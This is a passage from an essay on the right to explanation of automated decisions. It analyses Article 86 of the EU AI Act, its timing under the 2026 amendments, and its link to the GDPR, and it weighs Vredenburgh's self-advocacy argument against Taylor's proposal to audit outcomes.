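The GDPR's right applies only when a decision is automated or somebody relies heavily on an automated score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a second right, for decisions in which a person plays a larger part. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the main paragraph. The right belongs to anyone affected by a decision that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III to the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

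Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, though Article 86 excludes Annex III systems used in critical infrastructure. The organisation that uses the system must give the explanation, which in a case like CK's would be the phone operator. The explanation must also cover the system's role in the decision, which the GDPR does not expressly mention. A Rotterdam welfare recipient might learn from it whether an official had formed an independent view or had just followed the score.

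The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) campaigned for the article. Its paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) describes the article as applying only where other EU law does not already provide a right to explanation, and argues that the CJEU's reading of "meaningful" should govern both laws. BEUC also wants explanations to reveal possible breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of effective human oversight, so that people can complain to a regulator. The reasons for one decision and the model's weights would not normally reveal such breaches. Finding them would require records of how people built, tested and supervised the system.

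It is uncertain when people can begin to use the right. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave the date as 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) later postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, but FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so on paper it already applies. However, under the amendments, the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, so a lender could argue that no system on the list is legally "high-risk" before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 identifies the systems by referring to the list, which already exists. The amending regulation does not expressly settle the point.

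Even after December 2027, the Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Read literally, this exempts a private lender's old, unaltered model from Article 86. Anyone refused credit in the meantime would be wise to rely on the GDPR. The GDPR may change too. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the European Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025, and these were still under negotiation when the AI Act's amendments took effect.

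### Vredenburgh on self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to explanations, whatever the law provides, because they have an interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within the institutions that make the rules. People need it to plan, and to find mistakes and hold someone responsible afterwards.

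She thinks this calls for two kinds of explanation, one showing how an institution's rules led to a decision and another showing what is supposed to justify those rules. CK could use the first to work out that she was refused the contract because of her address, but she would need the second to argue that an address is a poor reason to refuse anyone a phone.

Vredenburgh's account closely fits the CJEU's reasoning, since the judges also derived the right from what people need to contest a decision. Her account goes further by including the justification. It also explains why neither the formula nor a reassuring letter would be enough for CK, because she could not easily act on the formula, and a letter that misdescribed the rule would lead her to argue against the wrong thing.

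Even an important interest does not establish how much harm others must accept to protect it. If a lender could give useful explanations only by adopting a less accurate model, other applicants might be wrongly refused. There was no such loss of accuracy in the Broward data. Where there is one, the argument from self-advocacy is a strong consideration that has to be weighed against the wrong refusals.

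### Taylor's doubt and her alternative

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), Elanor Taylor uses philosophical work on explanation to argue that the kind of explanation people have moral reasons to want is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. The weight of −3 on missed payments illustrates her concern, since nobody chose it for a reason that an applicant could dispute, whereas a committee might have adopted a rule for such a reason.

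Taylor recommends evaluating automated decision-making by its outcomes instead, as a better way to seek the benefits people hoped to get from explanations. For example, an auditor might have a phone operator accept 1,000 applicants whom the score would reject. If 950 of them paid their bills, the score would be a bad reason to refuse people like them, and the auditor could establish this without understanding the model's weights. The auditor could also check whether the score wrongly rejected women, or people from certain districts, more often than others.

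The Amsterdam pilot supports her, since the readable model's bias against women became apparent only when its results were counted. But different measures favoured different groups, so somebody has to choose which outcomes count, and owes an explanation of that choice to the people it disadvantages.

Outcomes are also little help in understanding an individual decision. A score could be right about 95% of applicants, and so pass the audit, but reject CK because the agency had recorded the wrong address. To find the error, she would need to see her own data and the rule applied to them.

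Taylor's doubt has less force in CK's case. According to the Vienna court's expert, the agency could have supplied a formula and the value of each factor, so an explanation existed and the agency refused to give it. The doubt is more serious for a network whose calculations nobody can interpret, but people could still provide part of what Vredenburgh asks for. A phone operator chooses to use a score, sets the level at which it refuses customers, and can say why it did both. If it can't justify those choices, CK can contest the refusal on that ground without knowing what happened inside the model.
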